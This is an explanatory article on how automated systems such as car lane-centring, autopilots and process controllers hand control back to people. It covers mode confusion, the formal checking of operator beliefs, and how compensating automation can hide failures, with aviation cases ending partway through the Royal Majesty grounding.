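# Gradual and abrupt handovers from automation, and the mode confusion they cause

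## How control passes between a machine and its operator

Automation is the use of a machine to do a task that a person used to do. An autopilot holds an aircraft's height and heading, and adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance behind the car ahead. In most such systems a person stays on hand, but their work changes from controlling to supervising. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, described this work as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The operator sets the goal, watches the result, and has to work out what is wrong and step in when a problem occurs.

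The person stays because the controller has limits. Its designers build it for certain conditions, such as motorways in fair weather with good lane markings. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary of the field, calls these conditions the operational design domain. Outside them, or after a sensor or computer fault, the controller may no longer be able to do its job. Somebody then has to carry on with the task, because an aircraft cannot stop in flight and a car can stop in moving traffic only at some risk. Machines also hand back control for other reasons. Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, mention traffic-jam assistants that disengaged once the driver's hands had been off the wheel for 10 to 30 seconds, and proposals to return control now and then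 just to keep the driver alert.

Much of the evidence on handovers comes from partial driving automation (SAE Level 2), in which the system steers and controls speed but the driver must supervise at all times. According to a chart in SAE Update (2022), people using such a system are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

### Authority, mode, and two ways to divide a task

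Authority is how much of the control action at a given moment the machine determines, and how much the person does. Lu and colleagues drew this as a diagram of switches and weights. For steering alone, a simplified version fits on one line:

u = S_a · K_a · u_a + S_d · K_d · u_d

Here u is the steering command that reaches the wheels, u_a is the automation's command and u_d is the driver's. Each S is a switch, either 0 or 1, and each K is a weight. In ordinary lane centring S_a is 1 and S_d is 0, so the automation has all the authority over steering. When both switches are 1, the automation and the driver steer together, and the weights set their shares. The automation can therefore give up authority either by switching from 1 to 0 or by having its weight shrink towards zero while its switch stays at 1.

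Both switches can also be at 0, which means nobody is steering. Lu and colleagues did not count this as a driving state because neither party is performing the task, but it occurs when a car's steering assistance cuts out and the driver has not yet reacted. The diagram also has a variable between 0 and 1 for how closely the driver is monitoring the road. This variable is independent of the automation's switches, so the machine can have the same authority over the car whether the driver is attentive or asleep.

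A mode is a state of the automation in which it follows a particular set of rules and responds to inputs accordingly. A Level 2 car, for example, has more modes than "on" and "off". UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for approving such systems, divides "on" into active and stand-by. An active system is helping to control the car, while a system in stand-by produces no control output, either because something prevents it from becoming active (inactive mode) or because it could become active but has not yet done so (passive mode). A driver who knows only that the system is on therefore does not know whether it is helping to control the car. Mode awareness is correct knowledge of the current mode and of what will change it, and mode confusion is the belief that the automation is in one mode when it is in another.

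In traded control, a person and a machine perform the same task at different times, while in shared control they perform it at the same time. Both terms go back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely operated machines for underwater work. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, complain that even specialists now apply "shared control" to any arrangement in which imperfect automation needs a human. In the stricter usage, a warning system does not share control, because it only advises and the person still has to decide and act. Nor does the computer that stabilises an aerodynamically unstable military jet, because no pilot could do that job alone. The division can also differ from one part of a task to another. A driver who steers with the help of a guiding force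 on the wheel while adaptive cruise control controls the speed is sharing the steering and trading the speed. Which arrangement is safer for cars is disputed, even among de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink.

### Requests, time budgets and fallback states

When control is traded, the operator needs some cue to take it back. A signal that gives this cue is called a takeover request. SAE International uses a narrower term, "request to intervene", only for Level 3, where the system does all the driving within its domain and the user may stop watching the road. A Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. The standard compares its user to someone who responds to a fire alarm without having been watching it. The Level 3 design therefore depends on the alert. At Level 2, an alert is officially only an aid, because the driver should already be watching the road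 and notice trouble without it, though in practice drivers may not be watching.

The time budget runs from a takeover request, or an unannounced failure, to the point after which nobody can avoid harm. It depends on the road, the speed and the traffic rather than on the driver's reactions. The driver has to notice, understand and act within that time.

A fallback state is the condition a system enters when it cannot continue normally, such as a reduced mode, a stop or a shutdown. For cars, the usual example is SAE International's "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. Systems at Levels 4 and 5 must be able to reach it unaided, and they may limit their speed on the way there. A proposed UN text for such vehicles, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls for them to finish fully stopped with the parking brake on, but does not specify how they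 get there. At Level 2, the driver is responsible for reaching a minimal risk condition, and the system's own fallback state may simply be off.

### How fast authority falls, and how clearly

Phrases like "sudden drop-out" and "smooth handover" don't distinguish how fast the machine's authority falls from how clearly the operator can tell that it is falling. A handover can be abrupt even when the system announces it. In an example in SAE International's standard, a camera fault stops a steering feature from detecting lane markings reliably. A message appears in the centre console at the same moment as the feature disengages, and the driver has to steer immediately. UNECE also treats speed and notification as separate duties. After a detected failure, the system must reduce its assistance gradually, if that is safe, and it must inform the driver.

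Combining the answers to the two questions gives four cases, which can all be illustrated with one example. A car with lane centring is travelling along a straight road. A camera detects the painted lines, and the system steers between them. Shortly before a left-hand bend, the paint has worn away, so the system has no lines to follow.

| | The system announces the loss | The system does not announce it |
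|---|---|---|
| **Authority falls in one step** | *Abrupt and announced.* A chime sounds and a message appears as the steering cuts out. | *Abrupt and silent.* The steering cuts out. There is no sound, and the display stays as it was. |
| **Authority falls in stages or by fading** | *Gradual and announced.* The steering force fades over several seconds while a tone and a message ask the driver to steer. | *Gradual and silent.* The steering force fades over several seconds with no signal. |

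When a handover is abrupt and announced, the driver learns immediately that they must steer, even if the message doesn't give the reason. But the machine then gives no help while the driver finds the wheel, looks up and judges the bend. The driver can use the whole time budget, but it lasts only until the car reaches the bend.

An abrupt, silent handover is worse than it first looks, because a car on a straight road keeps going more or less straight even when nothing is steering it. The loss of steering therefore has no visible effect at first, although the driver's time to respond is already running out. The first evidence may be the car drifting towards the outside of the next curve. "Silent" here means only that the automation does not announce the loss. A driver with both hands on the wheel might feel the steering force disappear, though that force is small on a straight road.

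When a machine announces that it is handing over and reduces its steering gradually, the driver can take up the steering as the assistance fades, and a clumsy first correction matters less while some assistance remains. The drawback is that for a few seconds it is hard to tell how much of the steering each is doing. A "take over" message does not indicate whether the machine is still supplying most of the steering or hardly any.

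If the system gradually reduces its steering without alerting the driver, the wheel still turns into the bend, but not far enough. The driver cannot tell from what they see whether the system is steering badly or disengaging. A driver with a light grip may even make up the difference without noticing, and end up doing most of the steering while believing the car is doing it.

Real systems fall between these extremes. A small icon that turns grey and a tone that sounds well before the system gives up any control both announce a handover, but the tone is much more useful. UNECE requires such early notice, with "appropriate lead time", when a Level 2 system detects that the car is approaching one of the system's limits. Another rule covers a case close to the example above. If the system reaches its limits, the driver is not steering and a front tyre begins to cross a lane marking, the system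 must avoid a sudden loss of steering support. It must keep helping as far as it can and give a visual warning together with a sound or a vibration. On paper, the regulation pushes manufacturers towards gradual, announced handovers.

However, these duties depend on the system detecting its limits. The same regulation allows for some limits that the system cannot detect, which the manufacturer must document while justifying why the car is still safe. Suppose the lane paint has worn away and the software follows a seam of tar as if it were a lane line. The system detects no limit, so it gives no warning, however well the warning is designed. A car that has met every requirement for approval can therefore still reach a limit without warning the driver.

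### Who starts the change

Transitions also differ in what starts them, which can be the machine, the person or something in the environment. Lu and colleagues classify transitions by who initiates them and who has control afterwards. When the same party does both, as when a driver switches off cruise control or automatic emergency braking cuts in, that party is usually ready for what follows. Transitions are risky when one party starts the change and the other ends up in control, as when an automated car hands over to its driver.

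Their scheme has no separate category for the environment. Worn lane paint would count as an automation-initiated change because the software acts on it. The difference still matters to the operator, because a driver may be able to see missing paint, heavy rain or the end of a motorway coming and learn to expect trouble there, whereas a failing computing module gives no such clue. An external event also doesn't always determine when the handover begins. SAE International describes a Level 3 system that crosses a short gap in the lane lines by using a digital map or following the car ahead, and issues a request to intervene only when a later gap lasts longer. Someone had to choose that threshold, and the driver may not know what it is.

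Operators can also misjudge which mode a machine is in after a change they started themselves. Under UNECE's rules, a driver who brakes harder than the system overrides its speed control, which then stays off until the driver takes a separate action to restore it. Pressing the accelerator also overrides the speed control, but it then resumes by itself. Two ordinary movements of the same foot therefore lead to different modes. For steering, the regulation caps the force needed to override the system at 50 newtons, about the weight of five kilograms. The low cap makes deliberate takeovers easy, and presumably some accidental ones as well.

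Whether the system announces a failure also affects who initiates the transition. If the system announces that it has lost the lane, the automation has initiated the driver's return to the task. If it does not, the driver has to detect the loss, work out what it means and then start to take back control, all in the same amount of time. Lu and colleagues class this as a driver-initiated transition.

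ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from a European road-safety group, reports that in January 2026 a UN working party backed rules that would let Level 2 cars begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, hands-off on motorways and hands-on elsewhere. According to UNECE's record of the meeting, Norway's representative was concerned that the change might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving. In each of these handovers, the operator needs to know when the machine's authority begins to fall and what they can still do about it. A driver whose hands are off the wheel cannot feel a steering force fade, and so has to rely on sight and hearing.

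## What mode confusion is and how it arises

Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode the automation is in. A mode error is an action that is wrong for the current mode, and an automation surprise is the moment when the automation does something the operator didn't expect. People often use the three terms interchangeably.

A person makes a mode error by carrying out an intention in a way that suits one mode while the device is in another, according to the psychologist Donald Norman, whose definition Sarter and Woods relate in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993). Typing a password with caps lock on is an everyday example. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, treats such errors as a breakdown between person and machine rather than a fault in either. They occur only when the user has lost track of the mode and the device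 responds to the same input differently in different modes.

Mode confusion is the mistaken belief behind such an action. An automation surprise occurs when the machine does something the operator did not expect or fails to do something they did expect.

Mode confusion, error and surprise can each occur without the others. Suppose a driver believes that lane centring is on when it is off, drives a straight mile holding the wheel, and then parks. The driver was confused but made no error and was not surprised. Surprise can also occur without confusion. In a survey by Sarter and Woods, some pilots described the control actions of a mode that flies a computed descent path as surprisingly abrupt, though they may well have known which mode they were in.

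Mode awareness therefore requires more than identifying the current mode. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to misidentifying the mode, not understanding how the machine behaves in it, and being unable to predict what comes next. Strictly, only the first is mode confusion, but an operator who cannot predict the next change is likely to be confused after it happens.

### Pilots who could fly the aircraft but not predict it

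Much of the early evidence comes from pilots of the Boeing 737-300, an airliner with a "glass cockpit", in which computer screens replace many of the dials. Its flight management system can fly a whole programmed route. Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 of these pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. Of those who replied, 45% agreed that there were still modes and features of the system they did not understand. Pilots with earlier experience of glass cockpits were much less likely to agree (11% of 19) than pilots without it (54% of 104). The gap was smaller for surprises, as 42% of the pilots with earlier experience said that the automation still did things that surprised them, compared with 72% of the others.

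Only about 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages are a poor guide to pilots in general. The incidents the respondents described are more useful, and the researchers used them to decide what to look for next. Sarter sat in on 15 training sessions with ten crews converting to the aircraft. The crews learned routine operations quickly, but in the later sessions they still had trouble with how modes interacted and with mode changes they had not commanded.

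In the third study, 20 pilots each flew an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had airline experience on the aircraft and six were finishing their training. The researchers built known trouble spots into the flight. During quiet periods, they asked questions without stopping the simulation, such as which mode indications the pilot expected to see next or how the pilot would get out of the current mode.

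Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but they did much worse with less common events. When asked how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on, 16 didn't mention disconnecting the autothrottle. Below 64 knots the autothrottle drives the engines towards takeoff thrust, so if a pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting it, it will push them forward again. Only five pilots could name both of the main indications that appear during the takeoff roll. There were three ways to leave approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the radio beams that guide it to the runway. Three pilots knew all of them, and seven knew none.

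The researchers deliberately filled the hour with awkward events, so these figures are not rates of confusion on an ordinary flight. Such gaps in knowledge may last because a pilot can fly for years without meeting a situation that exposes them, such as having to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots.

### Situation awareness, complacency and ignorance

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of everything that matters around them, including the machine, traffic, weather and terrain. A pilot who has lost track of a nearby aircraft has lost situation awareness without being confused about any mode. Another case is harder to classify. In the simulator, Sarter and Woods cut off the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the correct angle of descent. The aircraft kept descending at its current rate instead of following the beam, and some pilots took several minutes to notice. They had lost situation awareness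 because they had missed a fact about the outside world. But the autopilot had also started to follow a different rule, so if a mode is a set of rules, the pilots were wrong about the mode too, even though nobody had selected a new one.

Complacency means monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. A complacent operator may still know which mode the machine is in. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (Plum and Shi, 2025) describes a driver using a Level 2 system who gets a text message from their spouse and types a reply. The driver may believe that the car is in an automated mode in which texting is allowed, or may know that it is not and text anyway. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but only the first is mode confusion. Complacency can also lead to confusion. For example, if the steering assistance cuts out while the driver is typing, they will still believe it is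 on when they look up several seconds later.

Mode confusion means not knowing which mode is active now, which is different from not knowing what the modes are and what they do. Plum and Shi call knowledge of what the modes are and do Type 1 awareness, and knowledge of which one is active Type 2. Andre and Degani's *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (1997) shows that someone can have the first without the second, using an incident that happened to Degani, who researches mode errors. In slow traffic on a rainy night, he set his cruise control to 40 mph. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 mph for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten that the cruise control was still engaged, and the car had no indicator to remind him. He took his foot off the pedal to coast down the ramp. Just below 40 mph, the cruise control took over again, and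 he lost control of the car as it sped into an intersection, which was luckily empty.

The abandoned takeoff is harder to classify. About two thirds of the pilots did not understand how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff, which is ignorance. Another 15% knew its sequence of modes but failed to apply that knowledge to the question. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, and a written exam would probably not detect it.

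More flight experience does not reliably improve pilots' understanding of the automation either. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave 202 airline pilots written accounts of automation surprises and asked what had caused them. In one account, the aircraft overshot its approach course after a sharp turn, and 83% of the pilots with usable answers gave explanations that were all acceptable. In another, which involved a computed descent, only 21% did. Neither flight experience nor the source of a pilot's automation training predicted the results. Explanations got worse as the automation became more complex, so the design probably matters more than the pilots' diligence.

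### Routes into confusion

Each mode that designers add is another state the machine might be in, and designers rarely give each mode its own button and light. Andre and Degani give the example of a universal remote control with a single mute button for four devices. Someone watching a film presses it when the phone rings, and nothing happens because the remote is still in video recorder mode. Cars have a similar problem. Plum and Shi note that one vehicle can now offer both Level 2 and Level 3 driving.

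Other confusions start with a mode change that the operator did not command. In Sarter and Woods's survey, 28 reports concerned such changes. Most often, the pilot had chosen a rate of climb or descent that took the airspeed out of its target range. As a safety measure, the autopilot then switched by itself to a mode that protects the airspeed, and the rate of climb or descent could change dramatically. The pilot's belief about the mode was correct when they formed it, and they have done nothing since that would prompt them to check it.

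The same input can also have different effects in different modes, and sometimes the mode changes too quickly for a person to follow. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) analyses a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. A captain had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet and had armed "altitude capture", the function that levels the aircraft off at a chosen height. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off and, in doing so, disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the wheel that sets the rate of climb. Earlier in the climb, this would only have changed the rate. Now it cancelled the levelling-off, and since the capture function was no longer armed, the autopilot would have kept climbing indefinitely. At 5,000 feet the captain remarked,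 "Oops, it didn't arm", although it had, and stepped in. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

Weak displays make all of this harder to notice. The only sign that the autopilot would no longer stop at 5,000 feet was a small window that had gone blank. Sarter and Woods call this "cueing by absence". In their glideslope test, the indications also vanished, and some pilots took minutes to notice even though they were looking at the display. In other cases, the information was spread over several screens and computer pages, and pilots had to put it together in their heads at the busiest points of the flight.

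Finally, a machine that does several jobs can stop doing one and carry on with the rest. Only three pilots in the survey said that after a partial failure they could not tell which parts of the system were still working, but the same situation can easily arise in cars. When lane centring cuts out and adaptive cruise control stays on, the car may feel to the driver much as it did before.

### The operator's belief as a second machine

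Asaf Degani and the engineer Michael Heymann analyzed these problems formally. They describe the machine as a set of states, with events that move it from one state to another, and they describe what the operator knows from the manual and the display as a second, usually simpler set of states. This second description may leave out a great deal, as long as it separates the states that the operator must tell apart to do the task. If some sequence of events leaves the machine in one mode while the operator's description indicates another, the interface or the manual is inadequate. They also look for changes that the description leaves out, and for changes it includes that the machine cannot make.

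Degani's cruise control fails this kind of test. When cruise control is on but no speed is set, the car slows down after the driver lifts their foot off the accelerator. When a speed is set and the driver is overriding it with the accelerator, lifting their foot slows the car only to the set speed. The switches look the same in both cases, so even a driver who fully understands the system cannot tell what lifting their foot will do unless they remember their earlier actions, which Andre and Degani assume they should not have to do.

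Rushby automated the comparison with model checking, in which a program explores every possible sequence of events in a system with finitely many states. Let m be the machine's actual mode and b the mode the operator believes it is in. Each event e changes both:

(m, b) → (δ_M(m, e), δ_B(b, e))

Here δ_M is the rule for the machine's next mode and δ_B is the rule for the operator's next belief. The program starts from a mode and belief that match, applies every event to that pair, and then does the same to each new pair that results. It stops when no new pairs remain or when it finds a mismatch, in which case it prints the sequence of events that led there.

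For altitude capture, Rushby assumed a pilot who believes that the function, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen height or the pilot cancels it. The program took 0.24 seconds to find the captain's sequence of arming the function, coming close to the chosen height, and selecting a rate of climb. The researchers Leveson and Palmer had already examined the system by hand and suggested a repair. When Rushby added their repair to the model, the program found a new mismatch. He fixed that and it found another, but after one more change it found none. He also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief could flip at any moment, and this caused many mismatches. He then added a light that was on exactly when the function was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. With the repaired design and the light, the pilot's belief matched the machine's state after every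 action.

### A car with three modes

The method is easy to do by hand for a small system. Suppose a car's automation has three modes: steering and speed, speed only, and off. If the driver turns the wheel, the automation stops steering but keeps controlling the speed. If the driver brakes, it switches off completely.

| Car's actual mode | After the driver steers | After the driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
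| Steering and speed | Speed only | Off |
| Speed only | Speed only | Off |
| Off | Off | Off |

The driver believes there are only two modes, "on" and "off". "On" means the car controls both steering and speed. The driver also believes that turning the wheel does not change the mode.

| Mode the driver believes in | After the driver steers | After the driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | Off |
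| Off | Off | Off |

The pairs (steering and speed, on) and (off, off) count as agreement. The search starts with the system working and the driver knowing it, so the first pair is (steering and speed, on). If the driver brakes, the pair becomes (off, off), which is still agreement, and no further steering or braking changes it. If the driver instead turns the wheel, perhaps to avoid a pothole, the pair becomes (speed only, on), so the search finds a mismatch after one event. The driver still expects the car to steer round the next bend, but it will not.

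If the driver brakes next, the pair becomes (off, off), and the driver's belief matches the machine's state again. The driver may never learn that they were confused, and confusion that ends this way causes no crash and produces no incident report.

No belief with only these two modes can be right here, because "speed only" matches neither of them. Suppose the driver instead thinks that turning the wheel switches everything off. The same movement now leads to (speed only, off). The driver expects the car to slow down when they do not press the accelerator, but it holds its speed into the bend, much as Degani's car did on the exit ramp.

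The manufacturer could remove the middle mode by making the wheel switch off both functions. That would suit the driver who believes it already does, but the driver who thinks that steering changes nothing would then be wrong about the speed as well as the steering. The car could instead resume steering automatically after each correction, which would suit the driver who thinks the system stays on but confuse the one who thinks it is off. Whether a redesign helps therefore depends on what drivers believe, which model checking cannot determine.

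The analyst has to assume what the pilot believes. Rushby accepts this because his aim is to find designs that make errors likely, not to establish what any particular pilot thinks. There is some evidence that his assumption about altitude capture is plausible. Mauro and colleagues described to 89 pilots a case in which the aircraft had begun its capture manoeuvre, the pilot selected a lower altitude, and the aircraft kept climbing. About 42% gave no acceptable explanation. Many pilots therefore do not understand altitude capture well, but this does not show that they hold the particular belief in Rushby's model.

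A search of this kind also doesn't measure how often a mismatch will occur. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, found 23 transitions where a specification allowed more than one outcome, and 52 that broke at least one rule about how the interface should reflect the system's state. Such counts give the same weight to a transition that drivers trigger every day as to one they never trigger. The model of the machine may also be wrong, and Rushby did not know whether his matched the real autopilot. His method also leaves out pilots who understand the system correctly but are too busy to recall what they know. If the program finds no mismatch, that result applies only to operators who hold the belief it tested.

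### Finding out what operators believe

*Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 103 papers. The studies used questionnaires, interviews, eye-tracking, performance data and direct observation, often in combination, and most took place in simulators or laboratories. The reviewers found only one long-term study of everyday use, which followed Tesla drivers for six months. There is therefore little evidence about confusion that builds up slowly as people get used to a system.

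Probes, such as the questions Sarter and Woods asked in flight, are the most direct measure of what a pilot believes about the mode. But asking about the mode draws attention to it, so a pilot may work out an answer they would not otherwise have thought about. Questionnaires given afterwards avoid this problem but depend on memory and self-judgement. One common in aviation asks pilots to rate ten dimensions of their situation awareness on a seven-point scale. A pilot who was confused without knowing it could rate their awareness highly.

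Eye-tracking shows whether a person looked at the mode display, but not whether they took in what it showed. For example, the pilots who missed the loss of the glideslope would have scored well on a measure of where they looked.

Plum and Shi argue that researchers cannot safely infer mode awareness or confusion from a driver's behaviour. Behaviour is the most attractive measure because it is what matters for safety and is easy to record. Researchers observe how drivers react to an automation error, or whether they take up other activities when they should be watching the road, and count suitable behaviour as mode awareness and unsuitable behaviour as confusion. But a driver who is texting may know exactly which mode the car is in, and a driver with the wrong belief may still do the right thing, by luck or because the interface prompted them. Trust, workload, tiredness and willingness to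 take risks also affect behaviour.

One pilot answered the takeoff question correctly without understanding why his answer was right. He was among the four of 20 pilots who said at once that they would disconnect the autothrottle, but he thought this was simply standard procedure and did not know what would happen if he skipped it. A researcher who only watched him would have counted him as fully aware.

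Plum and Shi present no new data, so they cannot say how often behaviour misleads. They know of no standard test of mode awareness in driving, and recommend combining several measures to rule out other explanations. In the case of the texting driver, researchers could also ask which mode the driver thought the car was in. The driver may not answer honestly, since confusion is less embarrassing to admit than misuse.

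### Showing the mode and the way out of it

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, drew up fourteen design rules from a review of 120 articles and revised them after two rounds of feedback from practitioners. One rule is that a display should show the current mode, how the system works in that mode, what its goals are and what will make it change to another mode. The current mode should always be visible, and the system should give clear notice of any change. Another rule is that displays should let people predict what the automation will do next. Jalaeian and colleagues say the rules still need empirical testing.

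Under this advice, the three-mode car would have separate indicators for steering and speed instead of a single "on" light. The display could also show that turning the wheel cancels automatic steering and that braking cancels both automatic steering and speed control. A driver who read this would have no reason to hold either mistaken belief. But a driver who has just swerved round a pothole is probably looking at the road, so the car should also make a sound or vibrate the wheel when it stops steering.

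Dönmez Özkan and colleagues found that existing mode displays are often simple, but that adding useful information without overloading the user is hard. The wording also varies between car displays, which use terms such as "assist", "auto" and "manual". An aircraft's flight management system has far more modes than the example car, and listing every condition for leaving each mode would make it hard for the pilot to find the relevant one. Designers therefore have to choose which exits to show. Those that happen without a command are probably the best choice, because the operator has no other reason to expect them.

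If a car misidentifies a seam of tar as a lane line, even a perfect mode display would not help the driver, because the car is in the mode shown. Jalaeian and colleagues therefore add a rule that displays should help people see when the automation has misinterpreted its surroundings, even if the automation cannot detect the error itself. In this example, the display would need to show the driver which line the car is following.

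## Failures hidden by automation that keeps compensating

Even a controller that reads its surroundings correctly can hide a fault by compensating for it. The operator sees a steady reading while the controller makes larger and larger corrections, until it can correct no further.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge used this problem to argue against graceful degradation, in which a machine keeps working with reduced performance, functions or authority instead of stopping. Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about industrial process plants. The argument takes up only a few sentences of the five-page paper, which became a standard reference. A later review, *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years*, counted 1,800 works citing it by November 2016.

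### The case for failing obviously

Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Operators notice a failure through changes in the process they are watching.
2. A controller that compensates for the failure suppresses those changes.
3. The trend therefore appears only when the controller can no longer hold it back, and by then it is beyond control.
4. So "automatic systems should fail obviously".

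Operators depend on visible changes because nobody can watch a steady instrument for long. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. She concludes that alarms have to do the monitoring. But an alarm on a tank's temperature stays silent as long as the controller holds the temperature steady, so it is no more likely than the operator to detect a failure that the controller is compensating for.

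A controller's purpose is to suppress changes, so it can also hide the changes that would reveal a failure. Bainbridge calls this "camouflage" and contrasts it with a sudden, complete breakdown, which is relatively easy to identify.

Late discovery is especially harmful because the operator is by then poorly prepared to take over. Bainbridge reports that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who suddenly has to take over lacks that feel and may also be out of practice. They may set the process oscillating, and then be unable to tell whether its odd behaviour comes from the fault or from their own corrections.

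The conclusion is ambiguous. The premises support making failures visible, but not making a machine stop working when something goes wrong. Bainbridge seems to want more than visibility, since she rejects graceful degradation outright. The "Fitts list", a well-known inventory of what people and machines each do better, includes it as a human strength, and she thinks designers should not try to copy it in computers. But because automation can camouflage failures, she also makes the milder recommendation that the automation itself monitor variables for unusual movements.

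She cites Wiener and Curry's *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980) on the trouble with graceful degradation. They complained that autopilots had "a disconcerting way of failing 'gracefully'". Their two examples differ in kind from hers. In one, the autopilot of a Boeing 707 disengaged at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic, and the aircraft lost 30,000 feet in a spiral before the crew recovered it. In the other, the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 near Miami in 1972 were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. An altitude chime sounded, but they flew into the ground without detecting the descent.

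Both autopilots had stopped, so neither was compensating for anything. Only the aircraft's departure from its path was gradual. These cases support Bainbridge's conclusion by showing that crews can miss a quiet disengagement, but they are not evidence that automation camouflages failures by compensating for them.

### Fifty minutes of normal readings

A simple example shows how camouflage works. A tank of liquid gives off heat, and a controller holds its temperature steady by opening a cooling-water valve. At the start the valve is closed. Then a fault makes the tank give off more heat every minute, so that each minute it needs another 2% of the valve's range. If d is the cooling needed and u the cooling supplied, both as percentages of that range, then after t minutes:

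d = 2t

u = 2t until the valve is fully open, then 100

Suppose that each missing percentage point of cooling makes the temperature T climb by 0.1°C per minute:

dT/dt = 0.1 × (d − u)

For the first 50 minutes, d and u are equal and the temperature stays at its target. After that, the temperature is 0.1 × (t − 50)² degrees above the target.

| Minute | Cooling needed | Valve opening | Temperature above target |
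|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 0°C |
| 25 | 50% | 50% | 0°C |
| 45 | 90% | 90% | 0°C |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 0°C |
| 55 | 110% | 100% | 2.5°C |
| 60 | 120% | 100% | 10°C |
| 64 | 128% | 100% | about 20°C |

An alarm set at 5°C above target sounds at minute 57. If the tank suffers damage at 20°C above target, the operator then has seven minutes to find a fault that began almost an hour earlier. A display of the valve's position would have shown a 10% opening after five minutes, leaving the operator 59 minutes to find the fault.

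Real controllers do not cancel a disturbance perfectly, but the remaining error may not help the operator notice it. A common type of controller would let the temperature settle slightly above its target and hold it there, so the operator would still see a flat line.

If the controller disengages at minute 45, when the temperature is still normal, and the valve springs shut, the tank lacks cooling equal to 90% of the valve's range. The temperature rises by 9°C in the first minute. The alarm sounds after about half a minute, and damage begins after a little over two minutes. To prevent the damage, the operator must open the valve almost fully, even though every temperature reading before the controller disengaged was normal. A cautious opening of 20% or 30% would hardly slow the rise.

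If the controller had disengaged in the same way at minute 5, the operator would have had ten minutes before the damage began. Forty minutes of successful compensation reduced that time to about two minutes.

The example makes the fault easy to see on the valve display, because nothing else moves the valve. If ordinary changes in load also moved it by up to 30% of its range, the drift would stand out only after about 15 minutes, still 35 minutes before the valve reached its limit.

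### An autopilot at its limit

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP carrying 274 people from Taipei to Los Angeles, was cruising at 41,000 feet. Its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three and went out about a minute and a half later. With more thrust on the left, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could use only the control surfaces on the wings. It could turn the control wheel by no more than about 23 degrees.

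The flight recorder data in NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), from the US National Transportation Safety Board, show the autopilot running out of authority:

| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:05 | about 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (the limit) | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | level |
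| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

In the 35 seconds between the first two rows, the autopilot went from less than a third of its limit to nearly nine tenths, while the bank changed by about one degree. The captain's hands were not on the wheel, and he did not include the wheel in his regular instrument scan.

At 10:14:50 the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The wheel returned to its centre within three or four seconds, which removed the correction to the left. Ten seconds after the disconnection, the wheel was 59 degrees to the right, which was the wrong way. The aircraft rolled over and fell to about 9,500 feet before the captain stabilised it. Two people were seriously injured. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control".

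The accident fits Bainbridge's argument only in part. The crew knew the engine had lost thrust, because the flight engineer had told the captain. The captain watched the airspeed so closely as it fell from about 251 to 221 knots that he looked at little else. For the last 52 seconds before he disconnected the autopilot, his attitude indicator also showed the bank to the right growing, so the autopilot was no longer hiding it. The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights, and those crews restarted it and continued the flight.

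The autopilot did hide how little correction it had left. A crew can know that something has failed without knowing how close the automation is to its limit.

### Fallbacks that look like normal service

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot steered along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the receiver's antenna cable came loose about 52 minutes into the voyage. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading without allowing for wind or current.

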